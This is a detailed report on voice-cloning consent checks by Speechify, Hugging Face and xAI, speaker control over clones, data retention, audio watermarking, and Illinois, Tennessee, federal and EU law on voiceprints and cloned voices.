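Until September 2026, a developer using Speechify's API could satisfy the consent requirement by typing in the speaker's name and email address. Under the new process, described in Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the developer's program requests a phrase, the speaker reads it aloud, and the program sends that recording with the sample to clone. Speechify transcribes the phrase, checks the words, rejects the cloning request if the two recordings contain different speakers, and keeps the phrase recording as proof of consent. Each phrase expires after a short time and works only once, for the customer who requested it.

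Speechify's old method stopped working for everyone on 23 September. The company normally gives developers 12 months to prepare for such a change, but it shortened the period because it considered cloning without a consent check "a safety liability". Clones that customers had already made still work, including any for which the only evidence of consent is a typed name.

Speechify's customers submit files from their own programs, as xAI's Enterprise customers do, and Speechify still checks the speaker. It returns different errors for a misread phrase, the wrong speaker and an unusable recording, so an honest user knows what to correct. xAI could add the same steps without sending its Enterprise customers to the console.

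Speechify's consumer products may work differently. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, alleged that Speechify showed users a script but never checked whether they had read it, and that the only other safeguard was a box to tick. These are an advocacy group's allegations, though they are based on its own tests. Speechify's migration guide covers only the API, so it does not show whether the consumer products now check the script.

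ElevenLabs still seems to rely on a declaration for instant clones. The findings on Descript, Resemble AI, PlayHT and Lovo are more than 18 months old and may be out of date.

### How Hugging Face's consent gate works

Speechify's new check resembles the voice consent gate that Hugging Face had proposed almost a year earlier. Hugging Face published its demonstration with the code, so other developers can see how each step works:

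1. The software picks an everyday topic at random, such as food or the weather, and a language model writes two sentences. One states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model. The other adds a variety of vowels and consonants.
2. The speaker reads both sentences aloud. Hugging Face recommends taking the sound directly from a microphone and not allowing uploads.
3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and compares it with the two sentences.
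4. If the words match, the gate opens. The cloning model copies the voice from that same recording, and the user can type anything for it to say.

The second sentence is needed because the recording both documents consent and serves as the sample for cloning the voice. A statement of consent alone contains a limited range of sounds, so one of Hugging Face's examples continues with a remark about the smell of coffee.

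Cloning from the consent recording is neat, but two sentences capture little of the speaker's range. Hugging Face also asks for a neutral or polite tone, whereas xAI advises customers to record in the style they want the clone to use.

Developers can adapt the code to clone from other recordings, with a consent sentence that refers to those recordings. This gives the model better audio, but the gate checks only the words spoken, so these developers would need to add a voice comparison like xAI's.

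Hugging Face calls its work a basic demonstration, admits that artificial speech could still pass the gate, and plans to make it more secure.

### What the choices cost honest users

A declaration of consent is the easiest method for honest customers. A podcaster with a guest's written permission can clone the guest's voice from a published episode without arranging another recording. The company gets a promise that it can enforce later, but a dishonest customer can make the same declaration. A technical check makes it harder for dishonest customers to clone a voice without consent, but it also rejects some honest customers and makes others find a quieter room or a better microphone.

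A fixed statement lets lawyers and translators settle the wording once. An actor can record it in the studio along with the sample, and the customer can upload both files later. But anyone who obtains the recorded statement and another clip of the actor can use them to request a clone. Microsoft reduces this risk by including the name of the customer's company in the statement.

Requiring a new phrase for each consent check stops an impostor from reusing an old recording, but the speaker has to be available when the phrase arrives. Speechify tells developers to request the phrase only when the speaker is ready, because if it expires, the speaker has to record again. New phrases also make it harder to support more languages. Hugging Face's demonstration is for English, and each additional language would need software that can write suitable sentences and recognise them.

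Hugging Face's sentences show that a phrase can be both fresh and a clear statement of consent. The example passphrases xAI has published don't mention cloning, so reading one aloud is little evidence that the speaker agreed to it.

A company that restricts access to approved customers knows who its customers are and can ask what the voices are for. The restriction also excludes people with legitimate uses but no organisation behind them, such as an author who wants to narrate one book. xAI's console serves that author better than OpenAI or Microsoft does.

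Approving a customer does not show that a particular speaker agreed. An approved company can upload the wrong person's voice by mistake, or an employee can do it on purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore also require a statement of consent from the speaker. xAI's Enterprise documentation describes restricted access but no such statement, which is its most important difference from the other two.

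### People who have already lost their speech

OpenAI, Microsoft and Speechify would all accept old recordings as the voice sample from people who can no longer speak, but these people can't give the spoken consent that the companies also require. Hugging Face says people who have lost their speech are among those who could benefit most from cloning, yet its consent gate gives them no way to agree.

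Someone who expects to lose their speech has more options, because they can record a fixed consent statement early. They could record OpenAI's wording now, along with a good voice sample, and the two recordings would match even if their voice later deteriorated. However, OpenAI could change the wording, and they would still need access through an approved customer. Microsoft's statement would also require them to know in advance which company would use the voice. Speechify's phrases expire quickly, so they would have to create the clone while they could still speak.

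ElevenLabs' instant clone is the simplest of these services for people who have only old recordings, because it has the weakest check. A patient or relative can upload a family video and confirm that they have permission. That ease also helped Consumer Reports clone a colleague's voice, so ElevenLabs cannot keep the process this easy for patients without also making it easy for impostors.

Human review could separate the two groups. Customers can submit documents to support a professional clone through ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification*, which could help someone who cannot read the verification lines. ElevenLabs also runs a programme that aims to give voices to a million people with permanent speech loss, and patients and clinicians can apply directly, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' posts.

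A reviewer could consider a doctor's letter alongside consent the patient typed or gave through an eye-tracking device. This would take staff time and require patients to share medical information, but it would not weaken the check for everyone else. xAI has published no such procedure for individuals.

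## Who controls a voice once it has been cloned?

The customer whose account holds a custom voice controls it, so people who clone their own voices in their own accounts keep control. If the voice is in an employer's or client's account, the speaker has no further role in xAI's system after passing the two checks. Any control the speaker has over the clone then comes from their agreement with that customer or from the law.

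### What a team can do with a voice

Each voice belongs to a team, according to SpaceXSI's documentation, which describes no separate role for the speaker. A program with one of the team's API keys can generate speech in the voice, download the original reference clip, or delete both the voice and the clip. xAI advertises role-based access for teams, so an administrator may be able to limit what each member does, but the documentation describes no permissions for individual voices.

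A voice ID is useless outside the team, but the downloadable reference clip is an ordinary audio file with up to two minutes of clear speech. Anyone who has the clip could submit it to a cloning service with weaker checks, such as ElevenLabs' instant cloning.

After a voice is deleted, any program that still uses its ID gets an error, so a phone agent would need another voice. The documentation describes no way to restore a deleted voice. Deletion also doesn't affect speech the team has already generated and saved, or copies of the clip outside xAI.

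### When the speaker leaves the company

Suppose a retailer asks an employee to record a voice for its support line. She reads the passphrase and talks for 90 seconds, and her cloned voice is saved to the retailer's team. A year later, she takes another job and the retailer closes her access to the team.

The clone can go on answering calls, and she cannot delete it from her own account. Writing to xAI is unlikely to help. Under SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the privacy annex to the business contract, xAI handles personal data on behalf of the customer, in this case the retailer. If she asks xAI to delete her data, xAI will notify the retailer and, unless the retailer authorises more, tell her only to contact the retailer.

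The retailer is also at risk, because if she still had a working key on her last day, she could delete the voice the support line uses.

Even a retailer that agrees to delete the voice might keep the clip. As far as xAI's documentation shows, a retailer with an Enterprise contract could then upload it and make a new clone without her. Her agreement with the retailer would have to cover this and several other points that xAI's documents leave to the customer.

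| Issue | Position under xAI's documents | What her agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| End date | None | The clone stops speaking on her last day, or a fixed time later |
| Deletion | The team decides | The retailer deletes the voice, the clip and all downloaded copies, and confirms it in writing |
| Speech already generated | The retailer owns it "in perpetuity" | A date by which old greetings must be replaced |
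| Sale of the business | The contract can pass to the buyer | The buyer needs her permission to use the voice |
| New clones | No documented barrier on the Enterprise route | The retailer may not clone her again, with xAI or anyone else |
| Content | Anything xAI's policies allow | A list of permitted uses |

The ownership clause in SpaceXSI's business contract applies only between xAI and the retailer, so it does not override the retailer's promises to the woman whose voice was cloned. But she cannot rely on the contract herself, because it denies rights to almost all outsiders. If the retailer wrongly told xAI that it had her consent, xAI could take action for breach of the contract, but she could not.

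ElevenLabs' professional clones give the speaker more control at the start, because the speaker makes the voice in their own account and shares it with the company. xAI's documentation describes no way to share a voice between teams. To have the same control with xAI, an employee could generate the audio in her own account and send the retailer finished files. That would work for recorded greetings, but not for an agent that talks with callers.

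### What xAI keeps

xAI's contract sets a general limit of 30 days for keeping what customers submit and generate. There are exceptions for legal duties, for safety investigations and for other periods set out in the documentation or chosen by the customer. The reference clip must fall under one of these exceptions, since the team can download it for as long as the voice exists.

The text that a clone reads out and the resulting audio should normally be deleted within 30 days. *Security*, SpaceXSI's developer FAQ, states that xAI stores all API requests and responses for that long in case it needs to investigate abuse.

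None of these documents mentions the passphrase recording or the speaker embeddings that xAI computes for its similarity check. When a team deletes a voice, xAI removes the "underlying audio", which covers the reference clip but may not cover the passphrase recording or the embeddings. An embedding could help identify the speaker even after the audio is deleted. xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, listed biometric data among the sensitive information the company did not aim to collect outside recruitment.

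xAI promises not to train its models on API customers' inputs or outputs without explicit permission. The customer gives that permission, though its promise to hold all the necessary consents should oblige it to ask the speaker first. xAI may also use anonymised data for any lawful purpose, provided that nobody can re-identify it, which should rule out speaker embeddings.

#### A conflict over personal data

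One rule in the contract is hard to reconcile with voice cloning. Customers promise not to intentionally submit personal data except through Zero Data Retention, a setting under which xAI stores no content after answering a request. But a recording of an identifiable employee is personal data under most privacy laws, and xAI has to store some data for a custom voice to work.

If the contract is read literally, a customer who clones an employee's voice without the setting on breaks it. With the setting on, xAI would have to either break its promise to store nothing or refuse to keep the voice. xAI's list of features that the setting disables includes file storage and the history of live voice conversations, but not custom voices. The same page advises most customers to leave the setting off.

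xAI seems to have written these terms for text typed into a chatbot. The addendum describes the people whose data it covers as end users of the customer's products, which doesn't fit an employee who records a voice. Its examples of sensitive data include health and religion but not biometrics. Some Enterprise customers may have negotiated clearer terms. For the rest, the conflict matters because xAI disclaims responsibility for personal data that customers process without the setting.

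Under the addendum, if someone stole reference clips from xAI, the company would notify its customers, within 48 hours where feasible. Each customer would then decide whether to tell the speakers, unless the law dictated that decision.

xAI's public privacy policy probably does not fill these gaps. It includes a right to access, correct or delete personal data, which a service that tracks companies' terms records in ConductAtlas' *Right to access, correct, update or delete data*. But ConductAtlas' *xAI API data excluded from policy* (2026) quotes a clause that excludes data xAI processes for its API customers. That quotation dates from July, and xAI issued a new version of the policy in October.

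### Withdrawing consent

xAI's terms contain no procedure for a speaker to withdraw consent. The closest thing is the customer's promise that it "has and will maintain" the consents it needs, to the best of its knowledge. Because the promise is a continuing one, an employer who has received a written withdrawal can hardly claim to know of no problem. The employer could reply that it needed consent only to submit the clip, which it did long ago. The wording leaves room for both readings.

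A speaker whose former employer refuses to stop using the clone could also report it as a violation of SpaceXSI's Acceptable Use Policy, which gives an email address for reports. Such a report is different from a privacy request, which xAI would redirect to the employer. But the policy doesn't oblige xAI to investigate or to answer by a certain date. Beyond that, the speaker would have to rely on statutory rights, which vary by state.

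### Agreeing to a clone and agreeing to its words

A person who records a reference clip does not know what the clone will say, unlike someone who records a script. xAI checks the person's participation only once, and every later request needs just a voice ID, some text and the customer's key.

An employee might be happy for her cloned voice to be used to say "Your parcel is on its way" but object to its use for refusing refunds, chasing debts or advertising a political candidate. All of these uses could be lawful, and xAI's policy has no general rule against them. The clone can also cry, sing and speak languages she doesn't understand, and she would need a translator to check the recordings in those languages.

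Someone other than her employer may choose what the cloned voice says. xAI's contract lets customers build its services into products for their own users. A greeting-card app, for example, could let the public type messages for a cloned voice to read. The app's owner would be responsible to xAI for what those users typed, but listeners would hear it in her voice.

A speaker can approve a fixed script in advance. A live agent composes its replies during the call, so the speaker can approve only its purpose, instructions and the subjects it must avoid. The retailer could also let her review conversations afterwards, if it could do so without violating callers' privacy. An agreement that covers "customer support" without further detail leaves most of these decisions to the company.

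xAI's rules do limit what a clone may say in some situations. Customers may not pass off generated speech as human or fabricate endorsements, and they must be open about their use of AI. A support agent that introduced itself by the employee's name and let callers believe she was on the line would probably break these rules, even if she had agreed to the cloning. They protect callers from deception more than they protect the speaker from unwelcome words.

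### Tracing a recording to its source

If someone uses a voice clone to say something the original speaker never agreed to, the speaker may first need to find out who made the recording. An audio watermark can help by showing which company's software generated it. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in the sound that a matching detector can find later.

In a simple watermarking design, the software adds a secret sequence of pluses and minuses to the speech, one for each audio sample, too quietly to hear. The detector multiplies each sample of a recording by the matching plus or minus and adds up the results. These mostly cancel out unless the speech is marked, in which case the pattern pushes the total in one direction.

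If the pattern is 1% as strong as the speech, the total stands out from chance variation by a factor of about 0.01 × √*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. At 24,000 samples a second, this gives:

| Length of recording | Samples | Strength of the signal relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 24,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 240,000 | 4.9 |
| 1 minute | 1,440,000 | 12 |

About one in 15 unmarked recordings would reach a value of 1.5 or more by chance, but practically none would reach 12. The calculation assumes independent samples, which real speech does not have, and modern systems use more elaborate patterns. Even so, short clips are harder to check than long ones.

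Ordinary handling also weakens a watermark. Compression discards quiet detail, telephone lines carry only part of the sound, and changing the speed can misalign the pattern with the detector. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds noise and echo. Someone who wanted to remove the watermark could also feed the speech into another company's cloning tool, whose output would probably not carry it.

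OpenAI uses SynthID to put an inaudible watermark in audio from ChatGPT and its API. Its public checking tool, which used to cover only images, now covers audio too, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*. A positive result is informative, but audio that tests negative may still be AI-generated. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that the watermark may have degraded, or that the audio may come from an older model or another company's.

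xAI's voice documentation mentions no watermark or label in generated speech. The Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers to strip "embedded provenance metadata or watermarks", which suggests that some of xAI's products have them, but it doesn't specify which. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found none in xAI's text or images and did not assess its audio. xAI could be marking speech without announcing it. In that case, a victim would need xAI's help to find the mark.

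Since 2 August 2026, California has required large providers of generative AI to include a hidden disclosure in the audio they generate and to offer a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The rules apply to publicly accessible services with more than a million monthly users, which almost certainly includes Grok, but it is less clear how they apply to speech that developers generate through the API. The statute, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, also requires providers to offer users a disclosure that people can notice. Compliance was patchy at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined a group of providers that included Grok and found seven without a public detector, though Grok was not necessarily one of them.

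#### From the company to the user

A watermark that identifies only xAI would not show which customer made the recording. To identify the customer, xAI would need a customer code in the watermark or a stored copy of the request. It may no longer have the request after 30 days, and under Zero Data Retention it would never have kept one. If a victim learns of a fake call three months later, xAI could therefore have nothing left to search, unless an earlier complaint had led it to keep the data.

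xAI added a field called safety_identifier on 25 September 2026, according to SpaceXSI's release notes. When an app has many users, its developer assigns each a code, ideally a scrambled one that reveals no name or email address, and sends it in this field with every request. xAI can then attribute a violation to one user instead of to the whole API key.

xAI documents the field for its text services, including chat requests and batches, but not for text-to-speech or live conversation. xAI's API reference for voice, updated four days after the launch of the field, shows no equivalent. If someone used the greeting-card app to make a threat in a cloned voice, xAI could probably trace it to the app's key but would depend on the app's own records to find the person who typed it.

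## Which laws apply, and why is Illinois excluded?

xAI offers Custom Voices only in the United States, with the exception of Illinois, and has published no reason for either limit. The likely reason for leaving out Illinois is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets people sue companies that measure their voices without written permission. Other laws cover what customers do with a finished clone.

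SpaceXSI's documentation contained the restriction at launch. The revision of 15 October 2026 repeated it word for word, and the page had not changed again by 29 November. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, wrote that xAI excludes Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy rules. This inference is reasonable, but xAI has not confirmed it.

The restriction seems to apply to customers rather than speakers. The API can return an error that custom voices are "not enabled for this team", and the documentation has no rule about where the speaker lives. A company in Indiana could therefore hire an actor who lives in Chicago and clone her voice, and xAI might never learn where she lives.

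### What the Illinois act requires

The act's definitions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, list voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, eye scans, and scans of the hand or face. They contain no test for when a recording becomes a voiceprint. The act also covers any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company has converted or stored it.

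The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15* requires a company to get a person's written release before collecting their voiceprint. The company must first tell the person in writing that it is collecting the voiceprint, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

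An electronic signature is enough for the written release, and the act's definition of one includes an "electronic sound" that a person makes intending to sign. A clear notice and a button to click would probably do, and a spoken sentence might. xAI's example passphrase, "My voice is my key", would not be enough by itself, because it includes no information about what xAI collects, why, or for how long.

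The act lets an employer make the release a condition of the job, so it protects employees less than it might seem to. A retailer that wanted to use an employee's voice for its support line could legally require her to sign the release, at least under this act.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, a successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is greater, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Most of these cases are class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the total damages can be large even when each person's share is small.

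Damages used to add up even faster, because the same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose workers scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law so that each person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

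Suppose xAI had measured the voices of 10,000 people in Illinois without a proper release, and each person had tried twice to create a voice, making two recordings each time. That would be 40,000 measurements.

| Type of violation | If every measurement counted | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | 40,000 × $1,000 = $40 million | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million |
| Intentional or reckless | 40,000 × $5,000 = $200 million | 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million |

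xAI launched Custom Voices after the amendment, so only the last column would apply to it. For older lawsuits, the question was open until 1 April 2026, when a federal appeals court decided *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* recounts that several trial courts had applied the amendment only to later cases. The appeals court reversed them, reasoning that the amendment changed only the damages and not what the law prohibits, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

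### Is a speaker embedding a voiceprint?

No court has ruled on whether the act covers the speaker embeddings that xAI computes for its similarity check, but a recent decision against Meta suggests that it would.

In *Delgado v. Meta*, a Facebook user from Illinois alleges that Meta took her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only ordinary recordings and had never used them to identify her. In June 2026, Judge Susan Illston of the federal court in northern California refused to end the case. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, she asked whether Meta could identify the woman from her voice data, not whether it had. She also rejected the argument that people must formally register their voices before a company can have their voiceprints.

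The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. Dinzeo's *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (2026) reported that the judge found a factual dispute about what Meta's systems can do. In July, she refused Meta an immediate appeal because an earlier ruling, *Zellmer v. Meta*, already supplied the legal test, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). In *Zellmer*, a 2024 case about photographs, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that face measurements fall outside the act if nobody could use them to identify a person.

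xAI's embeddings would probably pass that test. Engineers design speaker embeddings to distinguish one person from another, and xAI also has account details that it could link to them. In its defence, xAI could argue that it compares two unnamed recordings with each other and never looks up who made them. If it deletes the embeddings straight away, it could add that it has no lasting means of identifying anyone. But the duty to get a release begins when a company captures a voiceprint, so prompt deletion would not obviously excuse it. Judge Illston also declined to define exactly when voice data becomes a voiceprint, and another court could draw the line differently.

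Even when the check works as intended, it may require xAI to measure the voices of the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a user reads the passphrase and then supplies a recording of a former boss. To detect the mismatch, xAI has to compute an embedding of the boss's voice, but the boss hasn't signed a release. The user's consent isn't enough, because the release must come from the person whose voice it is.

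Removing the check might not remove the legal risk. To speak in someone's voice, xAI has to store some representation of that voice, even if only the reference clip. A plaintiff could argue that anything detailed enough to reproduce a voice is detailed enough to identify the speaker.

A clone might also violate the act's rule that companies may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a person's biometric identifier, even with that person's consent. xAI charges for speech in a cloned voice, but it could argue that it earns its money from generating speech and not from the voiceprint, because a cloned voice costs the same per character as a ready-made one. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal judge in Seattle interpreted the ban as covering transactions that give someone else access to the data, including sales of a product that incorporates the data so closely that selling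 the product also passes on the data. It is hard to say whether a voice clone is such a product, and xAI may have excluded Illinois simply to avoid becoming the test case.

### Does the right to sue explain the exclusion?

Texas and Washington also regulate voiceprints, yet xAI offers Custom Voices in both. If xAI excluded Illinois because of biometric law, something in the Illinois act must concern it more than the Texas and Washington laws do.

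The size of the penalties cannot fully explain why Illinois is excluded. Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act allows up to $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed sum in Illinois. Texas has also collected more from individual companies. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which a Chicago law firm filed for people suing Meta. Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the same firm, puts Google's payment to Texas at $1.375 billion, for claims that included capturing voiceprints through Google Assistant. Facebook settled its Illinois face-recognition case for $650 million.

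The laws differ more in who can enforce them.

| Law | Who can sue | What they can recover | Custom Voices available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | Any person whose rights a company violated | $1,000 or $5,000, without proof of loss | No |
| Texas biometric act | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Yes |
| Washington biometric law | The state attorney general | Penalties under consumer law | Yes |
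| Washington My Health My Data Act | The attorney general, or a person with a loss to business or property | For individuals, the actual loss, which a court can increase | Yes |

In Texas, only one official can sue, and that official can decide not to pursue a small or well-meaning company. In Illinois, any customer can sue with the help of any willing law firm, and the fixed damages make even a technical mistake worth suing over. Texas also requires notice and consent but not a written release. Since January 2026, it has exempted much of the work of developing and offering AI, unless the system's purpose is to identify a specific person.

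Washington's biometric law is narrower still because its definition of a biometric identifier leaves out audio recordings and data generated from them, so it may not cover speaker embeddings. But the state's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template, and individuals can sue under it. Recording Law's *BIPA Explained*, a general legal guide, overlooks the My Health My Data Act when it calls the Illinois act the only such law that individuals can enforce.

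So a right to sue does not, by itself, keep xAI out of a state. xAI may be avoiding Illinois because people there can sue for fixed sums without proving harm. But with so few states to compare, the law's strict form of consent or its ban on profits could explain the exclusion equally well. Any of the three could lead a cautious lawyer to advise excluding Illinois, which has only about 4% of the country's population.

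None of this explains why xAI has kept the product out of other countries, though it might just be launching in stages. The law also doesn't force xAI to exclude Illinois. The company could write a proper notice, collect releases, publish a retention schedule and accept any remaining risk.

### Voice cases in Illinois

Illinois courts have received thousands of biometric lawsuits, most of them about fingerprint scanners that record workers' hours. Voice cases are newer, and the largest group concerns how companies train their models rather than how customers use them.

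The closest parallel to xAI's similarity check is *Wilcosky v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Voice ID, which helps Alexa tell members of a household apart. The plaintiffs say Amazon created voiceprints without the required notice and release, which Amazon denies. In November 2025, a judge allowed them to sue on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014, and an appeals court declined to review that order in March 2026. According to an October 2026 update to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025), a first attempt at mediation had failed and the two sides would try again on 29 October.

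In the first settlement over voiceprints, a small case, Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to 330 warehouse workers whose voices it had allegedly used to verify their identities. That is about $909 each before any legal fees, close to the statutory $1,000. The figures come from Meisel (2026), *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*.

Meisel mainly discusses nine class actions that Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed in May 2026. The plaintiffs accuse Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung of training voice models on their recordings without asking. xAI is not a defendant. Of the companies sued, ElevenLabs has the business most similar to Custom Voices. Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that ElevenLabs took recordings from other platforms, extracted "biometric signatures" and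 built them into its commercial models.

These claims are harder to prove than a claim about speaker comparison, which exists to measure a voice. A model trained on thousands of people's voices may not contain a separate, usable measurement of any of them. Google has asked the court to dismiss its case on similar grounds. It argues that the plaintiffs haven't identified which recordings it used or given facts showing that it extracted their voiceprints, according to *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a blog post by the privacy company Kaamel. The plaintiffs contend that the companies knew how to ask for permission. Google, for example, requires a recorded consent statement from people who clone their own voices.

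If the journalists win, excluding Illinois customers will not protect any company that trained its models on the speech of Illinois residents. The plaintiffs are suing as people whose recordings were publicly available, so it makes no difference whether they ever opened an account.

Musicians have brought similar cases against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims*, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows at least a dozen cases against AI companies as of the end of May, including three against Fireflies.AI, whose software records and transcribes meetings. Richards's *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (2026) reported one against Zoom in September.

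The meeting cases are relevant to Custom Voices because they also involve people who did not consent. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, a woman says the software captured her voice during a non-profit group's meeting. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes the allegation that the tool analyses everyone present, including people who don't know about it. If an impostor submitted a recording of someone's voice to xAI, that person would be in much the same position.

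Companies do better where the law is less demanding about consent. Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that Meta defeated a voiceprint lawsuit in California in September 2026, after the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data. A separate case against Meta under the Illinois act is ongoing.

### What a clone may be used for

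Biometric laws cover how a company measures and stores a voice. Other laws cover what people do with a cloned voice. Most of them are based on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, which varies by state. The Chicago plaintiffs have used both kinds of law. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) lists the Illinois Right of Publicity Act among the grounds of their case against Google.

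Tennessee passed the best-known law about cloned voices, the ELVIS Act, in March 2024, and it took effect that July. It gives everyone, not only singers, a property right in their voice, and it defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether real or simulated. That definition would cover a clone made from a skilled impressionist's imitation of a celebrity, which xAI's checks would let through.

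The ELVIS Act also makes toolmakers liable if they offer software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. xAI has a good defence because its console checks are evidence that the product is mainly for authorised cloning. The lack of documentation about checks on its Enterprise route weakens that evidence a little, though a customer's misuse of a general tool does not change the tool's primary purpose.

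#### Consent for one purpose

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the most useful American ruling so far for people who agreed to be recorded but not to how the recordings were used. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr. They say the clients told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. The clients turned out to be working for Lovo, an AI voice company, which allegedly sold clones of both actors' voices under invented names.

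In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims. The judge also rejected their argument that a clone infringes copyright by sounding like them, because copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice in it. The judge allowed claims for breach of contract, deceptive business practices, and violation of New York's civil rights law, which forbids commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. Part of a copyright claim about the original recordings also survived. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would justify a trial.

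Judging by the case, copyright is unlikely to help an employee whose former employer keeps using a clone of her voice, particularly if the employer owns the recording. State law may help if she can show that she agreed to one use and the company then used her voice for another, so it matters what she signed and how precisely it described the purpose.

Laws that took effect in California and New York in January 2025 make some contract terms about digital voice replicas unenforceable. They cover terms that let a company use a replica of someone's voice for work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. For example, if a retailer in Los Angeles asked an employee without such representation to sign away her voice "for any purpose",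 the clause could be unenforceable.

#### The federal bill

Congress has not yet created a national right of this kind. The NO FAKES Act would create one, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. The bill would give each person a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*).

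It then stalled in the full Senate. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reported that on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes. The description fits the NO FAKES Act, of which Blackburn is a lead sponsor. Since one senator was able to stop it, she had probably asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, which requires every senator's agreement. The bill could still pass through the ordinary process, but that takes more of the Senate's time, and the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

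Until then, a speaker's rights depend heavily on the state. A 2025 version of the bill would also have made companies liable for products designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, much as the ELVIS Act does.

#### Calls in a cloned voice

On 8 February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Businesses may still use these voices in calls, but they generally need the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for marketing calls.

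People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A business that made a thousand calls without the recipients' consent could owe between $500,000 and $1.5 million in damages. The obvious defendant is the business that makes the calls, not xAI.

The act does not require this consent when a customer calls a company and a cloned voice answers. A support line is therefore much safer legally than a sales campaign, even if both use the same agent and voice.

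In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts in private lawsuits don't have to follow the commission's interpretation of this law. A judge could now disagree with the commission's ruling and decide that a live AI agent's voice is not "artificial", although the ordinary meaning of the word makes that hard to argue.

### The rules in Europe

xAI does not offer cloning in Europe, but its customers may still have to follow European law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to any company with an establishment in the EU that handles personal data there. An American firm with a Paris office that cloned a French employee's voice would be covered, even if it did the cloning through an account in New York.

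A recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the regulation, so a company needs a legal basis for using it. Stricter rules cover biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. A company generally may not handle such data without the person's explicit consent or another specific exception. This test depends on the purpose of the processing, whereas the judge in *Delgado* asked what the company was capable of. Comparing voices to confirm who is talking would normally fall under the stricter rules. xAI's check is a less certain case, because it confirms that two clips match without establishing whose voice they contain. A clone that only reads out delivery notices probably needs just the ordinary legal basis.

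A speaker in Europe can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. xAI's contract has no procedure for withdrawal. Regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely to something their employer wants, so consent is a weak legal basis for a company's support voice. In Illinois, by contrast, the employer can demand a signature. European regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation.

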